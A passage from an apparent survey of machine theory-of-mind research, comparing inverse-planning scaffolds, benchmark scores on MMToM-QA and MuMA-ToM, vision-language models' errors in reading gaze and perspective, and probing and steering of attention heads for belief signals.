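The prior also affects the result. If people in this apartment wanted wine glasses three times as often as cupcakes, the two products would be 0.25 × 0.036 = 0.009 and 0.75 × 0.004 = 0.003, and the probability of the cupcake would drop to 75%.

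The hardest part is computing the likelihoods. Older systems ran a planner for every possible goal and belief, which takes too long in an apartment full of objects and containers. The systems below instead use a language model to estimate how likely each action is.

### BIP-ALM and LIMP

BIP-ALM, which Jin and colleagues published together with MMToM-QA, converts video and text into symbols. A vision module builds a three-dimensional map from each frame and lists where things are. GPT-4 turns the text into statements such as In(apple, fridge), and the two answer options into hypotheses about the person's goal and belief. The program merges the two sources, divides the video into one segment per action, and keeps a list of places where the person could still expect to find the object. A small language model, fine-tuned on records from the 1,000 training videos, then estimates how likely each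 action was under each hypothesis.

BIP-ALM scored 76.7% with the small model LLaMA 2. The best model without a scaffold, GPT-4 with machine-written captions of the videos, scored 56.2%. The training data alone can't explain the lead, because a video model that Jin and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data did no better than guessing.

GPT-4's mistakes show what the scaffold contributed. From the text alone, GPT-4 answered 97% of the true-belief questions correctly but only 12% of the false-belief ones, so it was mostly reporting where things actually were. When someone opened a container and closed it without taking anything, GPT-4 identified the person's goal correctly 2.7% of the time. It seems to have assumed that the person wanted something in the container. Inverse planning makes that answer less likely, since a person who wants chips and finds them will probably take them. With video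 and text, BIP-ALM scored 72.0% on these questions.

On MuMA-ToM, where two people may help or hinder each other, BIP-ALM scored 33.9%, about the same as guessing. It has no way to represent what one person wants for another. Shi and colleagues added this in LIMP, which also replaces the symbols with plain language:

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro describes what each person in the video does and says.
2. GPT-4o combines this with the text and fills in gaps. If Gemini reports only that someone "grabs some object", GPT-4o may be able to tell from the text that it was juice.
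3. GPT-4o turns each answer option into a hypothesis about a person's belief, social goal and idea of what the other person wants.
4. For each hypothesis, GPT-4o estimates the probability of every action and remark, given everything that happened before it. LIMP multiplies these estimates and chooses the most probable hypothesis.

In the question about Jessica, she is assumed to know that there is no magazine in the cabinet. Her directions to Kevin are therefore unlikely if she wants to help him and quite likely if she wants to hinder him.

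LIMP scored 76.6%, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o alone. Shi and colleagues suggest that language models are better at producing behaviour than at interpreting it. GPT-4o can easily write the lie that a person in Jessica's position would tell, but often fails to recognise such a lie when it reads one. Inverse planning has the model work out what a person would say or do, instead of asking it to interpret what they said or did.

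Neither system transferred well to the other's test. LIMP scored only 55.3% on MMToM-QA.

### AutoToM

BIP-ALM and LIMP use a fixed set of mental variables. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, had the program choose them for each question. AutoToM begins with the person's last action and the fewest variables that might be enough. GPT-4o suggests possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities, and the program rates the result:

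utility = −entropy − 0.02 × number of mental variables

Entropy measures how uncertain the answer is. It is 0 for a certain answer and 0.693 for an even split between two options. If the utility is below −0.693, AutoToM adds another variable, such as the person's goal, or goes back one action and tries again.

In one MMToM-QA question, Mark has searched a stove and four cabinets and is about to open the microwave. If he wants a salmon, does he think there is one inside? Someone who wanted salmon and thought the microwave had none would have little reason to open it, so AutoToM puts the probability of "yes" at 99.8% from the last action alone. The utility is −0.074, the negative sum of the answer's entropy (0.014) and a penalty for using three variables (0.06). This is above AutoToM's threshold, so it answers without considering the 22 earlier steps. The threshold is lenient, because with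 three variables AutoToM would accept any answer it rated at about 67% or higher.

The first version of AutoToM scored 75.5% on MMToM-QA and 81.4% on MuMA-ToM. When the researchers specified the variables by hand, it scored 79.8% and 84.0%, so choosing them automatically lowered the scores by about three or four points. Later papers report 83.0% for AutoToM on MMToM-QA. AutoToM is expensive to run, since the first version called GPT-4o about 31 times for each MMToM-QA question.

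### PDDL-MIND

Yi and colleagues dropped the probabilities and focused on keeping an accurate record. PDDL-MIND has fixed rules, written in a language for planning programs, for seven actions: moving, opening, closing, grabbing, dropping, asking and telling. Each rule specifies when an action is possible and what it changes. For example, a person can open a cabinet only if they are in the same room, and opening it marks everything inside as seen by that person.

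A language model translates the story into a starting state and a list of actions. An ordinary program then carries out the actions in order, skips any that break the rules, and notes what each person has seen and heard. The language model answers the question from these notes. The whole process takes three model calls per question.

Yi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with parts of the system removed:

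| GPT-4o with | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to reason step by step | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| The story translated into the rulebook's terms | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| The translation, checked by the program, with notes on who saw and heard what | 88.3% | 88.8% |

Translation raised scores more on both tests, and the checked notes added another nine to eleven points. When GPT-4o had to write its own rulebook, it scored 74.9% and 78.9%, so much of the success depends on human-written rules. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may partly reflect how well their rulebook suits these tests.

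A model can answer wrongly even when its record of events is correct. For example, Karen opens the fridge and the microwave, closes both and takes nothing. The record lists a bag of chips among the things she saw in the microwave. When asked whether she wanted chips or a remote control, GPT-4o noted that she had left the chips behind but still chose them as the answer. Of 40 wrong answers that Yi and colleagues inspected, 27 were reasoning errors like this one, and 13 came from a faulty record.

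### PIP-ToM

PIP-ToM, by Liao and colleagues, returns to inverse planning but keeps a separate store of evidence for each person. An event enters a person's store only if that person saw it, heard it or did it. In one story, Michael searches the fridge without success and later finds what he wants in the dishwasher. Both events go only into his store, so they can't count as evidence of what Mary believed when she spoke.

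A second step decides what each piece of evidence can support. It treats a remark, for example, as something a person said to influence a listener rather than as a fact about the room. The program then adjusts the likelihoods from the language model:

adjusted likelihood = min(1, original likelihood × factor)

A factor of 1 leaves the original likelihood unchanged. If that likelihood were 0.6, a factor of 0.5 would reduce it to 0.3 and a factor of 1.5 would raise it to 0.9. The factors come from fixed tables, and making them all 25% weaker or stronger changed the scores by only about one point on average.

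With GPT-4o, removing the separate stores lowered the MMToM-QA score from 95.0% to 86.8% and the MuMA-ToM score from 92.6% to 89.5%. The stores made little difference on true-belief questions, where the person's knowledge matches the facts. Removing the second step lowered the scores more, to 83.6% and 80.3%, close to AutoToM's.

Liao and colleagues also tried answering directly from how well each option matched the stored evidence, without inverse planning. This method gave an answer to 290 of the 300 belief questions in MMToM-QA, and all 290 were right. Most of that test's belief questions can therefore be solved by keeping careful track of the evidence. On goal questions, the version that used direct matching wherever possible scored 73.0%, compared with 90.3% for the full system.

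### The October 2026 comparison

The comparison by Liao and colleagues included GPT-5.4, a much newer OpenAI model than GPT-4o:

| | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with PIP-ToM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA: beliefs | 98.00% | 99.67% | 97.5% |
| MMToM-QA: goals | 49.67% | 91.33% | 88.5% |
| MMToM-QA: all | 73.84% | 95.50% | 93.0% |
| MuMA-ToM: beliefs | 89.67% | 98.00% | 98.9% |
| MuMA-ToM: social goals | 84.67% | 89.00% | 94.4% |
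| MuMA-ToM: beliefs about the other's goal | 82.00% | 96.67% | 87.1% |
| MuMA-ToM: all | 85.45% | 94.56% | 93.5% |

With the scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored 2.5 and 1.1 points higher than people on the two tests, but these leads are too small to show that it is better than the average person. On MuMA-ToM, where the overall scores were nearly tied, the system was about five points behind people at telling whether someone meant to help or hinder, and almost ten points ahead at telling what one person thought the other wanted.

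GPT-5.4 needed no help with beliefs on MMToM-QA, but its score on goals was at chance. Other models are also weaker on goals. In the tests by Yi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning step by step, scored 93.3% on beliefs and 51.5% on goals, and GPT-4o scored 85.3% and 43.5%. In the AutoToM experiments, SimToM, a method that prompts the model to take the character's perspective, raised GPT-4o's score on beliefs from 55.7% to 75.7% but lowered its score on goals from 32.3% to 26.3%.

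A model can score at chance on average without guessing. GPT-4 with captions scored 58.7% on one type of goal question and 1.3% on another, so its low average came largely from one consistent mistake. GPT-5.4 may also be getting some question types right and others wrong.

Many of the goal questions depend on noticing what someone did not take. For two of the four types, ruling out an object the person has seen and left behind is enough to answer the question. A list of what each person has seen makes this much easier. With PDDL-MIND's notes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.0% on goal questions and GPT-4o 85.7%. The scaffolds may therefore have closed most of the gap by supplying one fairly simple step that the models tend to miss.

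### What the model, the scaffold and perception contributed

Because Liao and colleagues ran the same scaffolds with several models, their results help separate the two. Each cell gives the MMToM-QA score first and the MuMA-ToM score second:

| Model | Alone | With AutoToM | With PIP-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.8% / 85.5% | Not tested | 95.5% / 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% / 63.6% | 83.0% / 81.4% | 95.0% / 92.6% |
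| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.2% / 48.3% | 65.0% / 37.8% | 84.2% / 85.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.0% / 47.8% | 62.7% / 30.1% | 87.3% / 83.9% |

Using PIP-ToM with both models cut GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-4o on MMToM-QA from 30 points to half a point. The choice of model still mattered, since the two small open models remained 8 to 11 points behind GPT-5.4 even with the scaffold. AutoToM lowered the small models' scores on MuMA-ToM, perhaps because their estimates of what people would do were too poor for inverse planning to use.

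Perception is harder to isolate. In the AutoToM and PIP-ToM experiments, the language model worked from a written trace of events that other software had extracted from the video and text. For MMToM-QA, the text even listed what was in the closed cabinets. PDDL-MIND received only text. The original text of MuMA-ToM leaves out part of each story, so PDDL-MIND presumably received the filmed part in words too.

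GPT-4o's scores without a scaffold are identical to those in the AutoToM study, where every method received the written traces. Liao and colleagues don't specify in their main text whether GPT-5.4 also received the traces when it ran without a scaffold. If it received the video instead, some of its 22-point improvement on MMToM-QA came from software that processed the video for it. Running GPT-5.4 without a scaffold, once on the video and text and once on the trace, would settle this.

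Shi and colleagues ran a similar check on MuMA-ToM with GPT-4o. The model scored 53.2% when given a correct list of the actions, only 2.6 points more than when given the video frames. LIMP scored 55.3% without inverse planning, 21 points less than the full system. Correct information about the events therefore helped GPT-4o little without a better way to interpret it.

A scaffold can't correct descriptions of events that never happened. LIMP's step for filling gaps raised the accuracy of its action descriptions from 54.4% to 86.6%, but some mistakes remain. If Gemini describes someone taking something from a fridge that they only opened and closed, LIMP will try to infer a motive for taking it.

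Scores from video alone are much lower. On MMToM-QA without the text, BIP-ALM scored 61.2% and people scored 68.9%. These scores depend on more than visual ability, because the video doesn't show what is inside a closed cabinet, but they do show how much the text contributes. The October comparison has no video-only results for GPT-5.4 or PIP-ToM.

PIP-ToM used both video and text, as did the people who scored 93.0% and 93.5%, so it is fair to compare the whole system, including the software that extracts the events, with them. For claims about GPT-5.4 itself, the relevant scores are 73.84% and 85.45%.

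### Is it fair to divide the work?

Someone building a household assistant has no reason to care whether one model does everything, as long as the assistant works out what its owner is looking for as reliably as a person would. People have to watch, remember and infer with the same brain, but a machine can watch with a camera system, remember with a database and infer with a language model.

Dividing the work also makes errors easier to find. When PDDL-MIND failed on a question about a man called David, Yi and colleagues could see from the record that the model had listed a kitchen cabinet as a room, so the program rejected his attempt to open it and the notes stopped after his first step. An error inside a single model leaves no such record. Developers can also replace a weak part without rebuilding the rest.

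*Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (2026) provides some evidence for this design from another test. A model that answered directly from the video was right 34% of the time. When a first stage estimated which way a person was facing and a second stage reasoned from that estimate, accuracy rose to about 50%. The first stage was right only about 60% of the time, which limited how much better reasoning could help.

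The stronger objection is that people supplied part of the social understanding. People, not GPT-5.4, wrote PIP-ToM's rule that a person can know only what they have seen, heard or done. That rule holds almost everywhere, so building it in is reasonable. Other parts are much narrower. PIP-ToM extracts some details from the questions with rules written for each task, and PDDL-MIND's seven actions don't include a shrug or an awkward pause. A scaffold can match people on questions about searches for salmon and magazines and still lack the rules or actions needed to interpret a footballer hiding his embarrassment.

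A model might also learn to do inverse planning without a scaffold. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small multimodal models to propose several possible mental states, each with a probability q. A planner or a language model then estimated how well each one explained the person's actions, and the model received a reward:

reward = Σ q × log(prior × likelihood) − Σ q × log q

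In Emily's case, with equal priors, the reward is −3.91 if the model assigns the cupcake a 90% probability, −4.02 if it is certain of the cupcake, and −4.42 if it splits the probability evenly. The model therefore earns the highest reward by reporting the same 90% that inverse planning gives, and the training data doesn't need to include what Emily wanted.

After training, the model produces its estimates in a single pass. In experiments in grid worlds and simulated households, these small models were faster and more accurate than scaffolded ones. The training requires a good estimate of how people with a given goal would behave, which is much easier to get for someone fetching plates than for someone trying to save face.

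## Errors in reading gaze and viewpoint

Under PIP-ToM's rule, people know only what they have seen, heard or done, so an observer has to find out what each person saw before applying it. The scaffolds could extract this from written events, but in ordinary footage the observer has to infer it from where people are looking and what blocks their view.

### How one early mistake spreads

Suppose a man moves some keys from a drawer to a bowl while a woman stands in the same kitchen. Her head is turned towards him, but her eyes are on her phone. To predict where she will look for the keys, an observer has to answer four questions:

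| | Correct | If the observer goes by her head |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze: what is she looking at? | Her phone | The man |
| Visual access: did she see him move the keys? | No | Yes |
| Belief: where does she think they are? | In the drawer | In the bowl |
| Action: where will she look? | In the drawer | In the bowl |

Only the first entry in the right-hand column introduces an error. The later entries follow logically from that false premise, but a tester who sees only the last answer will probably blame the model's theory of mind.

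Better reasoning can't repair this. If there are two possible answers, and a model judges visual access correctly with probability g and reasons correctly from there with probability r, its accuracy is:

accuracy = g × r + (1 − g) × (1 − r)

With g at 64% and r at 90%, the model answers correctly about 61% of the time, and perfect reasoning would raise this only to 64%. The second term counts cases where two mistakes cancel out, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model saw the scene correctly either. Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025), in *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, found a similar problem with questions about intentions. They tested four models on 30 images, and the smaller ones sometimes named the right intention while relying on the wrong visual cues.

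### Following the head instead of the eyes

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, tested whether models can tell what a person is looking at. They photographed a person at a table looking at one of two, three or four objects, then asked which object it was. In the first stage, 111 models answered questions about 900 photographs. The best of these models dated from 2024 and early 2025. Of the 111 models, 94 did not do significantly better than guessing, which would be right about 42% of the time on average. The 59 people who took the test, including those who failed attention checks, were right 89% of the time.

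A second stage, with new photographs, included GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025:

| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first stage | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, first stage | 58% | 43% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2, second stage | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GazeLLE, a specialised gaze model, second stage | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

GPT-4o was among the seven best models in the first stage. It scored eight to ten points above chance regardless of the number of objects, so it must have been right about half the time overall.

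The researchers varied the photographs to find out which cues the models used. When the objects stood closer together, most of the models they analysed made larger errors. This suggests that the models used the picture to find roughly the right part of the table. People did better when they saw the face from the front, where the eyes are easiest to read, but the three models that the researchers checked for this effect in the first stage did not.

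In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues separated head direction from eye direction. In some photographs, the man pointed his head and eyes at the same object, while in others he kept his head pointed at that object and moved only his eyes to another. GPT-5.2 was right 45% of the time when his head and eyes pointed the same way and 28% when they didn't. In 58% of the sets of photographs that differed only in the eyes, it gave the same answer for every photograph, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

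Besides relying on the head, GPT-5.2 must be bad at judging the head's direction, since it scored only 45% on photographs in which the head points at the right answer. Small images don't explain its errors, because its accuracy was 39% at both the lowest and the highest resolution tested, and people had managed with the lowest. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the errors come from the training data, in which people mostly face what they are looking at. Extra training on the new photographs raised GazeLLE's score from 16% to 34% when head and eyes pointed in different directions, which fits that explanation, but most of the errors remained.

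People judged only the first set of photographs, so there is no human score for cases in which the head and eyes point in different directions. A turned head may mislead people too, though probably less often. The models also had to answer with a letter and no reasoning. The newest general model in the study was GPT-5.2, so the results don't show whether models released in 2026 still judge gaze by the direction of the head. A missed cue was the most common cause of error on the social questions of Humanity's Sixth Sense in October 2026, but the cue could be anything from a phone to a raised arm.

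### What someone can see, and how it looks to them

The direction of a person's gaze isn't enough to show that they can see an object, because something may be in the way. Working out what another person sees is called visual perspective-taking, and psychologists distinguish two levels. Level 1 is working out whether the person can see an object. Level 2 is working out how it looks from where they are, such as whether a 6 on the table looks like a 9 from the other side. A question about hidden keys needs only level 1. Level 2 matters when someone says "the one on the left" and the listener has to know whether that means the speaker's left or their own.

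Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Recognition*, asked about both levels using the same 144 photographs, each showing a toy figure and one object. They also asked for the compass direction of the object from the figure, and the direction the figure was facing, with the top of the picture as north. The nine models they tested were released between February 2024 and November 2025. Here are three of them:

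| | GPT-4o | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the object is (compass) | 98.6% | 95.8% | 89.9% |
| Which way the figure faces | 72.9% | 64.6% | 55.6% |
| Whether the figure sees the object (level 1) | 87.5% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| Where the object is for the figure (level 2) | 59.0% | 39.6% | 35.1% |

The last answer follows from the first two. If the object is to the west and the figure faces west, the object is in front of the figure. Assuming independent errors, GPT-4o answered both of the first two questions correctly on roughly 72% of the photographs (0.986 × 0.729), but it scored only 59% on level 2. The same calculation gives 62% for Gemini and 50% for Claude, both well above their level 2 scores. The models therefore lost the most accuracy in reading the figure's direction, and another 13 to 22 points in combining it with the object's position.

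Some mistakes had nothing to do with perception. In 39 of the 144 cases, Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, responded that a toy figure can't see, although the question included an instruction to assume that the figure could.

In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate level 2 with a simpler task called FlipSet. A card shows characters such as "81", a toy monkey sits on the far side, and the model must choose what the monkey sees. About 76% of the answers from 103 publicly available models gave the view from the camera instead. In a control experiment, 24 of the models recognised 90.4% of the time that the monkey's view differed, but picked the supposedly correct view only 10.3% of the time.

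The reference answers are questionable, however. The card stands upright with the monkey behind it, so the monkey should see a blank back, or a mirror image if the print shows through. The reference answers rotate the characters by 180 degrees, as if the card lay flat between two viewers. When the card showed a "q", DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat answered that it would look like a "p" from the other side, which is the mirror image, but the reference answer was "b". Repeating the camera's view is still an error, since "q" is wrong whether the letter is mirrored or rotated, but the low accuracy is harder to interpret.

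### Whether understanding intentions requires perspective-taking

A model that can't take someone's viewpoint might still understand what they want. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, tested 37 models on both abilities. For intentions, they used IntentBench, a set of 100 questions about ambiguous social situations that is unrelated to the video benchmark of the same name audited by de Vries and colleagues. For level-2 perspective-taking, they used PerspectBench, which adapts a classic test by the psychologist Jean Piaget. In Piaget's test, a child has to say how three miniature mountains look to someone sitting elsewhere. PerspectBench uses cans and a doll instead.

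Every model scored above chance (25%) on the intention tasks, and GPT-4o scored close to people. No model scored above chance (29%) on the perspective-taking tasks. Larger models tended to do better on intentions but not on perspective-taking.

This bears on an old dispute in psychology over whether people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's position (simulation theory) or by applying general knowledge about how minds and behaviour are connected (theory-theory). Gao and colleagues suggest that the models do well on intentions by using contextual cues, without simulating anyone's point of view. For example, an observer who sees a woman pick up an umbrella and walk to the door does not need to picture the hallway from her position to conclude that she is going out.

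The experiment may not settle this, because the two sets of pictures are very different. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, models have probably seen more everyday scenes in training than dolls facing cans. They reply that unfamiliar or unclear pictures should produce scores near chance, whereas the models scored below chance, which suggests that the models kept choosing the camera's view. That is a good argument against poor visual perception as the main cause, but it is less convincing against unfamiliarity, because a model given an odd picture may well default to describing the camera's view.

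Across the 37 models, scores on the two tests were also uncorrelated (0.03). But if nearly all the models make the same mistake on one test, the small differences between their scores are a poor measure of ability, and a correlation would be hard to detect even if one existed. Even if models infer intentions without simulation, people may do it differently.

*Do Vision Language Models infer human intention without visual perspective-taking?* (2025) presents Omni-Perspective, a benchmark that deals with the mismatch between pictures by building questions at five levels from a single real-world image. Its more than 2,200 items cover three concepts and ten finer grades of difficulty. The 61 models tested followed the expected human progression from basic to advanced abilities, except in level-2 perspective-taking. The weakness therefore doesn't come only from comparing photographs of people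 with photographs of cans. Wang and colleagues object that three-dimensional scenes like these can't show whether a model fails to detect that the other person's view differs or fails to work out what that view is.

Newer evidence casts doubt on the other half of the result, that models are good at recognising intentions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, asked nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to describe animations in which one triangle coaxes, mocks or deceives another. The descriptions were scored from 0 to 5 for how much intention they attributed to the triangles. The models averaged 2.3, compared with 4.3 for adults in an earlier study. The true difference may be smaller, because the models saw 16 frames in a single image while people watched the film, and because models rather than people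 rated the models' descriptions. Four of the models got nearly the same average when the frames were in reverse order, which suggests that they made little use of the order of events. Models may be much worse at recognising intentions without faces, objects or a familiar setting to go by than their results on everyday photographs suggested.

### A request that depends on the speaker's view

The observer can ignore the woman's viewpoint in the umbrella case, but in the Director Task, an experiment psychologists use with children and adults, the speaker's meaning depends on what the speaker can see. A director stands across a table of blocks and says "move the largest block". A partition hides the largest one from the director, so the director presumably means the largest of the others. People also make mistakes on this task. In one version that Zhang and colleagues cite, adults reached for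 the hidden object 24% of the time and six-year-olds 52%.

Zhang and colleagues gave the nine models 12 such scenes. On average, the models correctly listed the blocks that the director could see 71.3% of the time, but moved the right block only 12.0% of the time. Gemini 3.0 Pro moved the right block in all 12 scenes, and seven models never did. With the partition removed, the seven models retested easily found the largest or smallest block, so they could follow the instruction. The models seem able to work out what the director sees but fail to use that information when choosing a block.

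Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, showed that part of such a break can come from the test. In September and October 2026, they asked models which block they would move, with and without first asking which blocks the director could see. In a third version, they included the question and stated that the director doesn't know about the hidden blocks and refers only to visible ones. The table shows how often the models chose the hidden block:

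| | Without the question | With the question | With the question and statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 2.5% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 18.1% |

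GPT-6 Astra, tested only with the question, chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies, so not all models from autumn 2026 have this failure.

Asking models about the director's view seems to change how they interpret the next question. They may then take "Which number will you move?" as a question about their own view. Changing the wording to "Which number does the director want you to move?" reduced choices of the hidden block by 12 to 76 points in six GPT models. Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning also supports this explanation. In 318 of the 334 cases where it chose the hidden block after being asked about the director's view, it had stated or implied that the director couldn't see that block.

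Choosing the hidden block may also not always be a mistake. The basic prompt describes what the director can see but not what the director knows, and someone can ask for a block they remember but can't see. The added statement removes this ambiguity, but not every model then chooses correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna still picked the right block in only 52.6% of replies. In another 44.3%, it chose the visible block with the largest number painted on it, which suggests it misunderstood "largest" rather than the director's view.

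The same question had the opposite effect in the earlier experiment, where it raised the average share of correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3%. GPT-5.5 was tested in both, and went from 0 to 10 correct out of 12 in the earlier experiment but from 92.9% to 79.9% in the later one. Guo and colleagues mention differences in scenes, labels and wording, but can't say which difference matters. Reasoning may matter too, since their models used a medium reasoning setting, while the 12.0% comes from models answering without written reasoning.

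A model's score for acting on someone's viewpoint can change by tens of points depending on how the test is worded. Many theory-of-mind tests ask what a person saw or knows and then, in the same prompt, what the person will do. Guo and colleagues recommend also asking about the action on its own, so that testers can tell how much of the error comes from the model and how much from the extra question.

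## Whether a high score shows theory of mind

High scores are as hard to interpret as failures on the Director Task. Suppose a model answers 95% of the questions on a false-belief test correctly. There are three likely explanations:

- The model represents other minds. It keeps track of what each person believes and uses this to predict what they will do.
- It has learned regularities of the test, for example that the right answer is usually the place where the object was at the start.
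- It has a narrower skill that is enough for the test, such as noting who was in the room when the object moved.

A skill narrower than theory of mind can still be real and useful. For instance, simple matching of evidence was enough for PIP-ToM to answer nearly all the belief questions in MMToM-QA.

All three explanations predict the same right answers on the original test, so researchers need other evidence to separate them:

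| If the model | On altered questions | On a new kind of task | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents other minds | It should still be right | It should still do well | The same activity should track a belief however the person came to hold it |
| Has learned regularities of the test | It should fail when the regularity no longer holds | It should do badly | Activity may track the wording or layout of the questions |
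| Has a narrower skill | It should be right wherever the skill applies | It should do well only if the skill applies there too | Activity may track a simpler fact, such as whether a door was closed |

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) cites two conditions that psychologists have proposed for a valid theory of mind test. The other person's mental state must differ from the test-taker's own, and it must be impossible to pass by using a simpler process. The second condition is hard to guarantee because nobody can list every simpler process in advance.

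### Altered stories

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that language models could solve classic false-belief stories about as well as nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one classic story, a closed bag has a misleading label, so a character who reads the label will be wrong about what is inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, which lets the character see the contents and changes the right answer, although most of the words stay the same. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had passed the original stories but failed this version.

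The failure suggests that GPT-3 relied on the usual pattern of such stories, but it may instead have lacked information about transparent containers. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story in small steps to find out where models go wrong. The models often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what it holds. Keller and Eisenmann mention that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. Such a model could reason well about beliefs and still give the wrong answer because it lacks information about transparent bags.

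De Haan and colleagues gave newer models 14 questions based on Ullman's alterations. They wrote new stories because models might have seen the published ones in training. On ten of the questions, Claude scored 100% when it reasoned before answering and 70% when it didn't. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When asked why, it corrected its answer.

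None of the models passed the other four questions, in which the object is in a transparent container or lies on something rather than in it. GPT-5 got half marks on the two questions with transparent containers, and every other score was zero. In one of the four stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. The expected answer is that Adu will notice the flower on returning, but Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

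That looks like a learned pattern. De Haan and colleagues suggest instead that the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the room, which is harder to do from text. The question may also be unclear, because a person who expects the flower on the chest might well look there first. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind.

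A reanalysis of existing results shows that testing only false beliefs can be misleading. On ParaphrasedToMi, a set of written stories similar to the Sally-Anne test, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5% correct on false-belief questions and 80.5% on true-belief ones.

### The same alteration in a video

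GridToM, the test in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, makes a similar change in animated scenes with three coloured rooms. A white triangle enters the red room while a yellow triangle watches. The yellow triangle then goes into the green room, and the white one moves from the red room to the purple room. The model has to say where the yellow triangle thinks the white one is. The answer is purple if the yellow triangle left the green door open and so saw the move, and red if it closed the door.

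Each pair of videos differs in whether the door is open. Guessing would get half of the questions right and both questions in a pair right 25% of the time:

| | Door open (true belief) | Door closed (false belief) | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, video and text | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o, video and text | 6.2% | 100% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o, text only | 14.2% | 100% | 14.2% |
| People, video only | 84.6% | 99.8% | 84.6% |
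| GPT-4o, video only | 69.6% | 30.4% | 5.6% |

GPT-4o's perfect score on false beliefs with video and text is little evidence of theory of mind, because the model nearly always chose the room where yellow had last seen white before going indoors, whether or not the door was open. With video alone, it chose white's final room 69.6% of the time, both with the door open and with it closed. The door changed the model's answer in the right direction in 5.6% of the pairs and in the wrong direction in another 5.6%, so the door had no effect on average.

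The true-belief answers depend on a rule that yellow can see everything outside through an open door. A real doorway shows only part of a corridor, which probably explains why people did worse with only the video. It doesn't explain GPT-4o's errors with text, because the text states that yellow can see everything. Doubao-1.5-Pro, a language model from ByteDance, by contrast, answered every question correctly from the text alone. These results date from the first half of 2025, and newer models may do better.

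### Finding and steering a belief signal

The GridToM researchers also looked for signs of beliefs inside two open models. They studied the models' attention heads, small components that each combine information from different tokens. For first-order beliefs, the procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Give the model a video, a text description and a statement about what the yellow triangle believes. In some examples the statement is right, and in others it is wrong. For false beliefs, also compare a video limited to what yellow can see with one that shows everything.
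2. Record each head's output, a list of numbers, at the last token.
3. For each head, train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell the right examples from the wrong ones using that output alone.
4. Select the heads whose probes are most accurate on examples they were not trained on.
5. While the model answers new questions, push the outputs of those heads in the direction that the probes associate with right examples.

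The last step is called steering, and it changes a head's output by simple addition:

steered output = original output + α × σ × θ

θ is the direction the probe found, σ is how much the head's output normally varies along that direction, and α is the strength of the push. The model's parameters do not change.

Probes on many heads were accurate, and steering improved the answers. With video and text, LLaVA-Next-Video rose from 53.2% to 63.8% on true beliefs and from 42.8% to 51.6% on false ones. It got both questions in a pair right 22.0% of the time, up from 0.8% but below the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen2-VL rose from 26.6% to 60.4% on true beliefs and stayed at about 97% on false ones. Its reported score for getting both questions right is 31.2%, but the two separate scores imply at least 57.8%, so these scores can't all come from the same answers.

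VisionToM, a method Liu and colleagues tested on first-person videos from EgoToM, combines two corrections. The first is meant to make the model rely more on the picture. They make small changes to the pixels that lead the model to a wrong answer, then calculate how each attention head's output differs between the original and altered frames. For the second, they keep the video the same and compare the heads' outputs for right and wrong answers. They sort the wrong answers into clusters and train a small network for each one to shift that cluster's outputs towards those for right answers.

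They calculated the corrections on 30% of the questions and tested them on the rest:

| | Goals | Beliefs | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video-7B | 61.5% | 38.9% | 24.0% |
| The same model, steered | 74.5% | 45.3% | 29.7% |
| Steered in a random direction | 62.1% | 39.2% | 25.4% |
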